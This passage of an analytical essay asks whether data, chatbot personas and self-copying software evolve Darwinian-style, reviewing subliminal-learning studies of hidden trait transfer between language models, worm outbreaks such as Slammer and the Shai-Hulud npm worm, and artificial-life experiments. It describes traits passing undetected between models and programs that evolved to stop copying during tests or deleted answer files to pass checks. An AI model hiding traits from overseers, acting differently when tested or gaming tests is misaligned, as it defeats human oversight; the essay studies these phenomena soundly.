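Something like this can happen with data. An office full of spreadsheets in one format buys software that reads them, and the software saves new files in the same format. If someone deleted every spreadsheet, the office would still produce new ones in that format. The model also weakens one objection to Blackmore's favourite example, which is that Google builds each list of results afresh instead of copying the last one. The lack of copying may not matter if pages that rank highly attract links that keep them high.

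Papale and colleagues' model only sorts two types that its programmers supplied, and it cannot produce a third. They acknowledge this, and note that too much stability, like too much heredity, leaves no room for new variation. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones in the same way, but no pebble becomes more durable. The "new replicators" argument is alarming only if data gets better at spreading, and the model would need a source of new variants for that to happen.

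### Posts in a ranked feed

Recommendation systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos to show each user, are the most familiar candidates for machine selectors. They do less copying than the size of their audiences might imply, because when a million people see a post, most of their screens display it without anyone copying it further. A lineage begins only when somebody reposts the item, uploads it again or makes something similar. Users introduce variation when they cut a clip differently or rewrite its caption, sometimes with an AI tool.

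It is much harder to tell whether people or software do the selecting. Suppose that software shows one caption for a clip to 1,000 people and another to 1,200, and 1% of viewers repost what they see. The captions get 10 and 12 reposts. They would get the same numbers if the software showed each to 1,000 people, but 1% reposted the first and 1.2% reposted the second. The covariance is the same in both cases, although the software selected in the first and people selected in the second. Even in the first case, the software may have favoured the second caption because earlier users clicked on similar ones, in which case people selected indirectly.

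Counts of how far posts spread cannot settle this, but a platform could do so by showing both captions to random audiences of equal size, then comparing the results with those when the ranking software is on.

Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Text to Life*, a survey of research on artificial life and language models, that generative AI takes part in producing, transmitting and selecting cultural items such as texts and images. This seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the third premise, and it is an observation rather than a measurement. Anyone who uses these sites can see that captions and video formats change and that people imitate the successful ones. The argument that machines are the main selectors rests mostly on how much the software ranks, which doesn't show whose preferences the ranking follows.

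### Text that trains later models

Language models now write a growing share of the text that companies collect to train new language models. Each new generation mostly picks up habits of wording and behaviour from this text, rather than the text itself.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran this loop for ten generations with two open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. One version of the experiment kept all the passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger language model scored highest, using tasks such as answering questions from the passage. The researchers then measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures.

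Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Only the quality filter sustained it. The random filter is like the backup system. It discards a lot of text, but without regard to its content, so the covariance is zero on average. With the quality filter, a machine does select the text, but it applies criteria that people chose, and the resulting text is more useful to people.

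Without a filter, the text declines because models rebuild it, in Sperber's sense, instead of copying it. Each model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so the text drifts towards what the model was already disposed to write. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) confirms earlier findings that fresh data stops the decline, and that diversity disappears faster if selection favours text to which the model assigns a high probability. There is no sign that the loop, left to itself, produces text that gets better at spreading.

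In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger form of inheritance, "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before training, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

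The trait seems to pass to the student through a slight bias in which numbers the teacher writes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers, and that hiding these from the student mostly prevents the transfer. In the original experiments, the trait transferred only when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes later work in which a trait passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects.

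Evolution requires a trait to be passed on more than once. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the owl whenever a question asked it to choose an animal. They then trained ten generations in sequence, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on lists of numbers from its predecessor. The first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% by the tenth generation, while the untouched base model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

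The owl trait was inherited, but imperfectly, and after the first step its rate fell by about a tenth per generation. By the same arithmetic as for the two headlines, a rare variant that loses a tenth of its copies each round needs a copying advantage of about 11% to avoid becoming rarer. The owl trait had no copying advantage, since every model in the chain had exactly one successor.

The figures probably also overstate the effect. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three chains because the starting models' answers passed the numbers-only filter at high rates. The share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight starting models that differed only in random seed.

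Other experiments each supply one of the missing conditions. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often picked up a favourite colour related to the teacher's instead of the same one, which is a kind of variation. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to selection by machine. The student writes its own answers and sees none of the judge model's writing. The judge, which has a hidden preference, scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student still picks up the preference, although a person reading the answers would see no trace of it. To a first approximation, the preference transfers through a covariance between the judge's scores and the student's leanings, which closely parallels the Price equation. The experimenters detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

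Researchers disagree about how much any of this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, a training method that needs less computation because it adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect vanished in their tests when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one setting, student models named wolves 50.4% of the time when the prompt matched the one from training and 12.9% of the time when there was no prompt. An untrained model named them 8.9% of the time. But the effect appears reliably in OpenAI models that researchers train through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not publish how that training works.

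Vo and colleagues saw the same dependence on the prompt. Without the usual system prompt, their tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the models' measured internal activity was still shifted in the owl direction. When the researchers added that shift to an untouched model, it began to mention owls. A trait could therefore be present in a lineage even if no ordinary test detected it.

Hidden inheritance between related models is well established under particular training conditions, and in one experiment a machine did the selecting. None of these studies shows a trait becoming more common because it causes more of the text carrying it to reach later models. Real training data also mixes text from many sources, and Vo and colleagues leave open whether hidden traits survive the mixing.

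### Chatbot personas that users repost

One proposed example is already circulating online. In September 2025, Adele Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* a pattern she found by reading hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct character, often one fascinated by spirals, and they began posting its manifestos and poems. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas". She found almost none before January 2025 and a surge in early April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

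The text that people copy comes in several forms. "Seeds" are short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are longer files that define one particular persona, so that a user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. People also copy manifestos, many of which are explicitly meant to get into future models' training data. The text varies because users and chatbots keep rewriting it.

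Users, moderators and AI companies all take part in the selection. Users decide what to paste and post, and moderators delete much of it. Which seeds work depends on the chatbot, and AI companies decide which chatbots remain available. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes one user's joke, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Some users may post because they believe that the persona is conscious and needs their help. The process is still Darwinian when people act out of kindness, since text containing pleas for help may get more reposts than text without them, much as promises of good luck help chain letters spread.

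There is good evidence that people copy these texts, but much less that a seed passes on a persona rather than merely triggering one. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. But she also found that almost any model will produce such personas fairly easily if someone tries, and that GPT-4o did so without a seed. The seeds therefore seem to trigger a persona already latent in the model, much as hearing laughter makes people laugh. The timing also fits this explanation, because Lopez mainly suspects that an update to GPT-4o on March 27 caused the April surge, and a product change would explain a sudden surge better than gradual improvement in the seeds.

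*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 follow-up, tried to derive predictions from the comparison with parasites. If the personas still had much the same style and attracted the same kind of user in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. One commenter objected that companies copy a model's weights without errors, so selection has no variation to work on. This is true of the weights, but users rewrite and pass on the seeds. Another commenter pointed out that a chatbot can redesign its message for its audience without waiting for selection. Seeds could then improve quickly, but through a process closer to advertising than to natural selection.

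By then the number of cases seemed to be falling. In December, one commenter rechecked cases they had tracked from the beginning and found only about half still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk guessed that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, and a third person thought that the end of GPT-4o had stopped new cases from forming at scale. These are impressions rather than counts, but they suggest that the personas depended more on one unusually receptive model than on the seeds' ability to spread.

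The seeds would allow a better test, since many are in dated public posts. A researcher could run early and late seeds on the same model to see whether the late seeds produce the persona more often, then check whether the late seeds descend from the ones users reposted most.

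## What has self-replicating software done so far?

Chatbot seeds spread only if people repost them. Viruses and worms copy themselves, so they are better evidence of how far software can spread, how much harm it does and how hard it is to remove. Their record goes back more than forty years. Worms have repeatedly spread faster than people could react, and some kept spreading for years after their authors abandoned them. But the most expensive one cost roughly $10 billion, about 0.01% of world output that year, and most did far less damage.

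### The first worms

The first well-documented worms were meant to be useful. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wanted to use the computers that stood idle there at night. In *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), they describe programs that searched the laboratory's network for idle machines, copied themselves onto those machines and divided a large task among the copies. If one machine failed, the worm looked for another.

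One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning, computers all over the building had crashed, including some in locked rooms. When someone restarted a machine, the worm copied itself there and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy had become corrupted so that it could still spread but not run properly, which would make it an accidental mutation, though not a useful one. They stopped every copy with an emergency command they had built in, but about 100 machines were still down.

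Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on November 2, 1988. He didn't design it to destroy anything. Before settling on a machine, the worm checked whether another copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would defeat this check by faking the answer, so he made the worm ignore the answer one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up on each machine until the machine could do little but run them.

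The Morris worm is usually estimated to have infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, but this figure was little better than a guess. The US General Accounting Office estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm's code overnight and sent out fixes, which ended the outbreak within days. Some sites got the fixes late because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. The worm could infect only two families of computer.

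Both outbreaks ended completely, which later became rare. The networks were small, and many of the people who ran them knew one another.

### A model of an outbreak

A worm that tries internet addresses at random spreads much like an infection in a crowd where everyone mixes with everyone else. The simplest model is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = aI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones (infected or not), and a is the rate at which each copy infects new machines at the start. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected. At first this share is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially and double every ln 2 / a. Later, more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected, and growth slows to zero as I approaches N. Starting from a single copy, the worm infects 90% of the vulnerable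 machines after about ln(9N) / a.

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001, fits this model well. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Code Red's population doubled about every 37 minutes and that it infected more than 359,000 machines on July 19. With those figures, the formula gives a little over 13 hours to reach 90%, which is consistent with the worm spreading within a day.

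Code Red's creator had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of the month, which ended the first outbreak. Restarting a machine removed the worm, because it existed only in working memory, but the machine could be infected again if it lacked Microsoft's patch. Microsoft had released the patch a month earlier, but many administrators still hadn't installed it. Code Red returned on August 1. Computer Economics, a research firm, put the total cost at about $2.6 billion, mostly for clean-up work and lost productivity.

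The logistic equation leaves out removal. If people clean each infected machine after an average time T, then one copy makes, on average, this many new copies before it disappears:

R = aT(1 − I/N)

A worm's population grows only while its reproduction number, R, is above 1. R is the average number of new machines each copy infects before it is removed. Each copy of the Code Red worm at first infected a new machine about every 53 minutes. To stop its early growth, people would have had to clean machines within about 53 minutes of infection, on average, day and night.

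Patching instead lowers R by reducing a. If half the vulnerable machines receive the patch in advance, a worm that picks addresses at random finds a target half as often, so a and R both fall by half. Cleaning a machine without patching it is much less effective, because the worm can infect it again. The number of infected machines then settles at the level where R is 1. If aT is 2, half the vulnerable machines stay infected indefinitely, and if it is 1.1, about 9% do. The worm dies out only if aT falls below 1.

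### Slammer

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned that attackers could quickly take control of vast numbers of machines. Five months after presenting the paper, all three helped analyse a worm that had spread around the world in minutes.

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a 376-byte program that attacked Microsoft's database software. It began to spread on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, about 260 times as fast as Code Red, and that the worm infected at least 74,856 addresses in the first half hour.

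With N = 75,000 and a = ln 2 / 8.5 seconds, the formula gives a time of two and three-quarter minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each copy infected seven machines a minute. That rate doesn't quite match their doubling time, and using it would shorten the answer to about two minutes.

The real outbreak probably took longer. Moore and colleagues say only that Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, because their instruments could not time it more precisely. Its spread followed the logistic curve at first, then fell behind because it was clogging the network. Early on, each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second to reach other machines. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have made roughly 300 million attempts a second, but the total peaked at about 55 million because the copies were competing for bandwidth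 with each other and with ordinary internet traffic.

Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. At the start, each copy infected a new machine about every 12 seconds, so bringing R below 1 would have meant cleaning machines within about 12 seconds of infection. Network operators reacted quickly by the standards of the time, and within an hour many had blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used, which few important services needed. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before. They concluded that defences against worms this fast would have to be automatic.

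Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic caused airlines to cancel flights, stopped some of Bank of America's cash machines from working, and disabled the data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues warn that a worm with a destructive payload, or one that attacked more widely used software, would probably have been far worse. They add that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack might have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

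Both warnings are reasonable, but a worm that spreads faster doesn't necessarily infect more machines. Slammer spread much faster than Code Red but probably infected fewer machines, because it could infect only computers that ran one product and lacked a six-month-old patch. Its author had also made mistakes in the code that chose addresses, and every copy inherited those mistakes, so each one kept cycling through a limited list of addresses.

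### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread more slowly than Slammer but infected far more machines. It exploited a flaw in Windows itself that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. Estimates of its peak range from a few million infected machines to about 15 million.

The infected machines generated a new list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's operators could use them. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, so the group had to persuade registries all over the world to cooperate. Conficker's operators controlled millions of machines but did little with them apart from installing some spam software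 and a fake antivirus program. The harm the worm did depended on what its operators chose to do with it, so its size is a poor guide to that harm.

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm began encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The National Health Service in England cancelled around 19,000 appointments, and the British government later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion.

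The main outbreak ended the same day, with a good deal of luck. Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered it for about $10 to track infections, then discovered that any copy that reached the address shut itself down. Microsoft had released a patch two months before, and now took the unusual step of releasing one for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported.

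NotPetya, which struck on June 27, 2017, is the most expensive worm on record. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. From there it spread through the internal networks of companies that did business in Ukraine and left their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

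Up-to-date patches did not reliably protect against NotPetya, because it could also use passwords from one machine to get into others. It spread less widely than it could have because it mostly looked for machines on the same company's network rather than on the wider internet, and because it disabled each computer within about an hour of infecting it. A disabled computer cannot infect anything, so T was short. Like Blackmore's parasites, a worm can destroy its host and still spread if it has already reached others, but destroying machines quickly reduces its spread.

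Maersk also benefited from a chance difference between its offices. NotPetya wiped every available copy of the data the company needed to rebuild its network, except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the worm arrived.

### Worms in open-source packages

Since 2025, the most active worms have spread through packages rather than by searching the internet for vulnerable machines. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers publish for others to use. A modern program may depend on hundreds of packages by people its author has never met, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, delivers them automatically.

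Krebs on Security (2025) reported in September that a worm researchers called Shai-Hulud had infected at least 187 npm packages, briefly including some from the security company CrowdStrike. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals the developer's passwords and access keys and publishes them online. If the stolen keys allow it, the worm also publishes infected versions of the developer's own packages, through which it can spread to other developers.

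A second wave in November was larger. CyberScoop counted almost 500 infected packages and more than 26,000 exposed repositories (project folders on the code-sharing site GitHub) in less than 24 hours. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New 'Shai-Hulud' Supply Chain Attack* put the number of packages at 640 and reported that this version erased a user's files if it could not spread to more repositories.

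Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked two more campaigns in April 2026. Another began on May 11. The next day, what seemed to be the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, according to the internet infrastructure company Akamai (2026). ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes a further attack that month, in which one hijacked account published 639 infected package versions in an hour.

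In August, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages that together had over two billion installs a month, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a count three times as high. The two billion figure measures how often people normally install these packages, not how many people installed an infected version. If the infected versions had been available for one hour, there would have been fewer than three million installs in that time, some of them of older, clean versions.

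In October, when the official Tensorlake package became infected, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) titled a post *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. He writes that once an attacker has the first stolen account, the rest is automatic. He is right about the spread within a wave, but programmers improved the worm between waves. CyberScoop's *Mini Shai-Hulud returns, compromising hundreds of npm packages* links several waves to one group, TeamPCP, and describes the group's latest version as more capable than the previous ones. Because the source code is public, anyone can make further improvements.

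Defenders have one big advantage over these worms that they lacked against Slammer. The company that runs npm can delete an infected version for every user at once, which shortens T for all its copies. ITPro reports that the 639-version attack in May was over quickly. npm has also tightened its rules. Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* (2025) notes that the November wave came just before a December 9 deadline, after which old-style access keys would stop working. In 2026, npm began holding each new package for five to fifteen minutes to scan it for malware.

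Scanning has not been enough. In September 2026, 111 days after the May attack, four packages with exactly the same malicious code got past npm's scanners, even though defenders had already analysed the worm.

Cleaning up is difficult in other ways too. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports a warning from Sygnia, a firm that helps companies recover from attacks. Some victims used their own infected packages internally, so the worm could return when they restored a clean computer. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reports that in the Tensorlake case, cancelling a stolen key, the obvious response to the theft, could trigger the destruction of files.

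### Why old worms survive

Stopping an outbreak rarely removes every copy. The Conficker worm is the best-studied example, because the working group controlled its web addresses and researchers could count the infected machines that kept contacting them. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned the worm.

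Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on Conficker. The number of infections fell even more slowly than the number of machines running Windows XP, so the worm was persisting even as people replaced their computers. Infections lasted longest in countries with less developed technology and more unlicensed software, whose owners may avoid updates. Victims also have no reason to look for an idle worm, and internet providers may not bother to contact customers about a threat that others have already neutralised.

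PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, spread without anyone directing it. Groups linked to the Chinese state have used it for over fifteen years. In 2020, one of them, Mustang Panda, released a version that copied itself onto USB drives, probably to reach offline computers. According to SecurityWeek, this version infected so many machines that the operators probably abandoned their server because they could no longer manage them all.

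Those machines kept trying to contact the server. In September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over its unused internet address for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it over six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day.

SecurityWeek also reports 20,000 new infections a day. At that rate, and with a steady daily total of about 100,000, the average infection would last only five days, which is hard to believe of a worm that hardly anybody was removing. PlugX doesn't assign an identifying number to each infected computer, so Sekoia could count only internet addresses. Many internet connections change address regularly, so many of the "new infections" may have been old ones at new addresses.

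The fairly steady daily total is better evidence, and it suggests that R was close to 1, with new infections roughly replacing those that ended when people reinstalled their operating systems or threw away their computers. A worm with R near 1 can last for years without anyone's help.

PlugX was technically easy to remove from a single computer but almost impossible to eradicate. One reply from the server could trigger the program's built-in command to delete itself, but this left the worm on any USB drives that the computer had infected, and plugging one in could start the infection again. Aimé and Meslay wrote that this way of spreading made the worm "nearly unstoppable". They also designed a more thorough method that cleaned drives, but it worked only on drives that were plugged in at the time, and it meant rearranging files on strangers' computers. Neither method could reach a computer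 without an internet connection.

Sending commands to other people's computers is also legally risky, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infections, 22 expressed interest in removing them and ten went ahead, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. They sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly eleven each. Some addresses presumably belonged to whole offices, but we would also expect repeated messages if infected drives kept bringing the worm back.

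A US court allowed the FBI to use the same approach. The operation cleaned more than 4,200 American computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server. The two figures can't be compared reliably because a computer's IP address can change, but the clean-up probably missed many machines.

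The Sality virus, which first appeared in 2003, has lasted even longer. At its peak, it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to a Europol estimate reported in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). In 2026, it was still on more than 15,000. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), it survived because infected machines passed instructions directly to one another, leaving no central server to seize, and because it kept infecting new files without any effort from its operator. Over the past eight years, he used it mainly to steal cryptocurrency and made at least $150,000.

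Sality also shows how accurate copying can hold a replicator back. According to CrowdStrike, a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the operator's network instead of upgrading it. The infected machines therefore communicated in 2026 as they had twenty years earlier, and every weakness in that system was permanent. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike and police forces in several countries used those weaknesses to cut the machines off from their operator. The virus remains on the machines, and the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that other organisations are working with internet providers to find and notify the victims.

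The history of the Retadup worm shows that leaving old infections in place is risky. Retadup spread mostly through Latin America and used its victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. In 2019, the antivirus company Avast found a flaw in how infected machines communicated with their control server. French police replaced the server with one that exploited the flaw to make the worm delete itself. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* reports that this removed more than 850,000 infections, one of the most successful clean-ups on record. Avast also found that the criminals' own server was infected with a different virus, apparently by accident.

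But some copies of Retadup survived, and around 2024 someone began registering the web addresses the worm had once used for instructions. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that these addresses have since been distributing other malicious programs, and that the security company Kaspersky has protected about 15,000 systems from the revived worm. It is unclear whether the original author is behind the revival. Aimé and Meslay had warned that this could happen after they bought PlugX's address for $7, and said the same method had worked in other cases.

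## Can software evolve without a programmer?

Programmers wrote nearly all the improvements in the worms described so far. Researchers have studied for decades whether self-copying software can improve without a programmer, mostly in simulated worlds where the programs can do no harm.

### Von Neumann's description and machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. His design has a coded description of the machine, a constructor that follows the description to build a new machine, and a copier that duplicates the description without interpreting it. The new machine receives the duplicate, so it can repeat the process.

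This separation determines which errors later generations inherit. If the constructor leaves out a part, the new machine is faulty but its description is still correct. If the copier makes a mistake in the description, every later machine built from that description has the change. Biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells, where some molecules copy DNA and others read it to make proteins.

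Computers come with most of this arrangement built in. A program in memory can be copied as text or run as instructions. The computer already has a processor to read those instructions, so the program doesn't have to build a new one.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes an experiment that began with a single self-copying program. Tom Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a simulated computer called Tierra with room in its memory for 60,000 instructions. The first program, which he called the ancestor, was 80 instructions long and could do nothing except copy itself. It measured its length, requested a free block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy to run on its own.

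The programs took turns using the processor. Each could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run the code of any other. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. On Ray's laptop, the ancestor's descendants filled that much of the memory in about two minutes, when there were around 375 of them.

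Ray also made the copying unreliable. Tierra flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, so roughly one in 12 to 31 of the ancestor's offspring contained an error. It also flipped bits at random elsewhere in memory.

In Tierra, one flipped bit was enough to create a parasite. Tierra's programs locate sections of code by searching for short patterns of marker instructions. In the ancestor, the pattern at the start of the copying routine differs by one instruction from the pattern at the end of the program. If a flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second, the program calculates its length as 45 and produces a 45-instruction offspring without a copying routine. This offspring can't reproduce alone, but if an ancestor is nearby, the offspring's search finds the ancestor's copying routine, which it can run to reproduce.

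Some programs then evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs of one resistant type, which was 79 instructions long, the parasite soon died out, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite then overcame this resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, drove the parasites extinct. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control and used the parasite's processor time to copy itself.

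Nobody wrote any of these abilities into the programs. In other runs, the programs evolved to be almost six times as efficient within a few hours. One technique that evolved, copying several instructions on each pass through a loop, is also common among human programmers.

Tierra therefore shows that self-copying programs can gain new abilities on their own. But every ability Ray describes is a way of getting copied, and nothing else brings any advantage in Tierra. A later system, Avida, gives programs extra processor time if they perform calculations. Its programs do evolve to perform them, but the experimenter has decided which calculations are rewarded.

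### Self-copiers from random bytes

Ray had to write the ancestor himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether a self-copying program would appear without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a minimal programming language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands in BFF, and most of the others do nothing.

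In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for up to 8,192 steps and then separated the two halves. Commands could overwrite any part of the pair, so both programs could change. No program received a score, and nobody chose which ones to keep.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. Self-copiers present by chance at the start can't explain the result, because programs took over within 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs. When the researchers planted a working self-copier at the start, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. In the others, it was probably overwritten or damaged before it could spread.

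In some versions, evolution continued after the first self-copiers took over. When the programs used the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, the first self-copiers moved only two bytes at a time, which was slow. Later ones used the chip's built-in command for copying whole blocks of memory, and they usually replaced the earlier kind.

The 2024 paper concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs interact and modify one another, since they appeared about as often with random mutation switched off. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, disagrees. By then the team could test each program directly for self-copying. In the soup, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million tests on average. Completely random programs took 29 million tests, but only 94,000 when half of their bytes were useful ones. Interaction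 is therefore a fairly poor way of finding self-copiers, though still essential for a takeover, because a program can't spread if it never interacts with another.

The choice of language makes a much bigger difference. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by chance. They then altered SUBLEQ so that a 25-byte program could copy itself, but still none appeared after billions of program runs.

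The chance that 25 random bytes match a particular 25-byte program is about one in 10⁶⁰. Many different programs might work, which improves the odds, but not nearly enough. The Slammer worm, which was unusually small, was 15 times as long. On ordinary computers, the first self-copier in any lineage will almost certainly have an author, so the practical question is whether it can evolve afterwards.

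### Programs that got past the experimenter's limits

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which evolving programs did something researchers had tried to prevent or never considered. In one, Charles Ofria, a co-creator of Avida, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

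Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. During the test, they appeared not to reproduce. Ofria made the test inputs random. Programs then evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by measuring speeds in the main environment instead.

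Ofria's test deleted the fast copiers it could detect, so only the undetected ones remained. None of this required a program to understand that it was in a test.

The collection also describes software that repairs bugs by evolving changes to a program. In one case, the program was supposed to sort a list, and the test checked only that the output was in order. An evolved version passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another case, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and an evolved version deleted the file.

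These stories show clearly how selection exploits a badly designed test. Researchers submitted them because they were surprising, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Why the experiments stay inside a virtual machine

Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. He thought programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate, because their code would keep changing. Tierra's programs use instructions that no real processor can execute, so outside the simulator they are "nothing more than data".

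He also doubted that real machine code could evolve much. He called it "brittle", meaning that almost any random change would break a program. He therefore designed Tierra's language to tolerate errors. It has only 32 instructions, and programs find code by searching for a pattern instead of using an exact address, so a program still works if it moves.

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how brittle ordinary software is. They randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the search tool grep, changing only code that the programs' tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%.

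Weak tests partly explain why altered programs still pass. For four small sorting programs with tests that covered all of their code, an average of 26.7% of altered versions passed. The researchers then examined 35 passing versions of one of these programs by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Many of the changes, such as repeating a calculation or altering the spaces in the output, made no practical difference.

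These results contradict Ray's claim that a mutation is almost certain to break a program, but only for mutations like those Schulte and colleagues used, which moved whole statements or instructions that a programmer had already written. A copying error instead flips a bit and can turn an instruction into nonsense.

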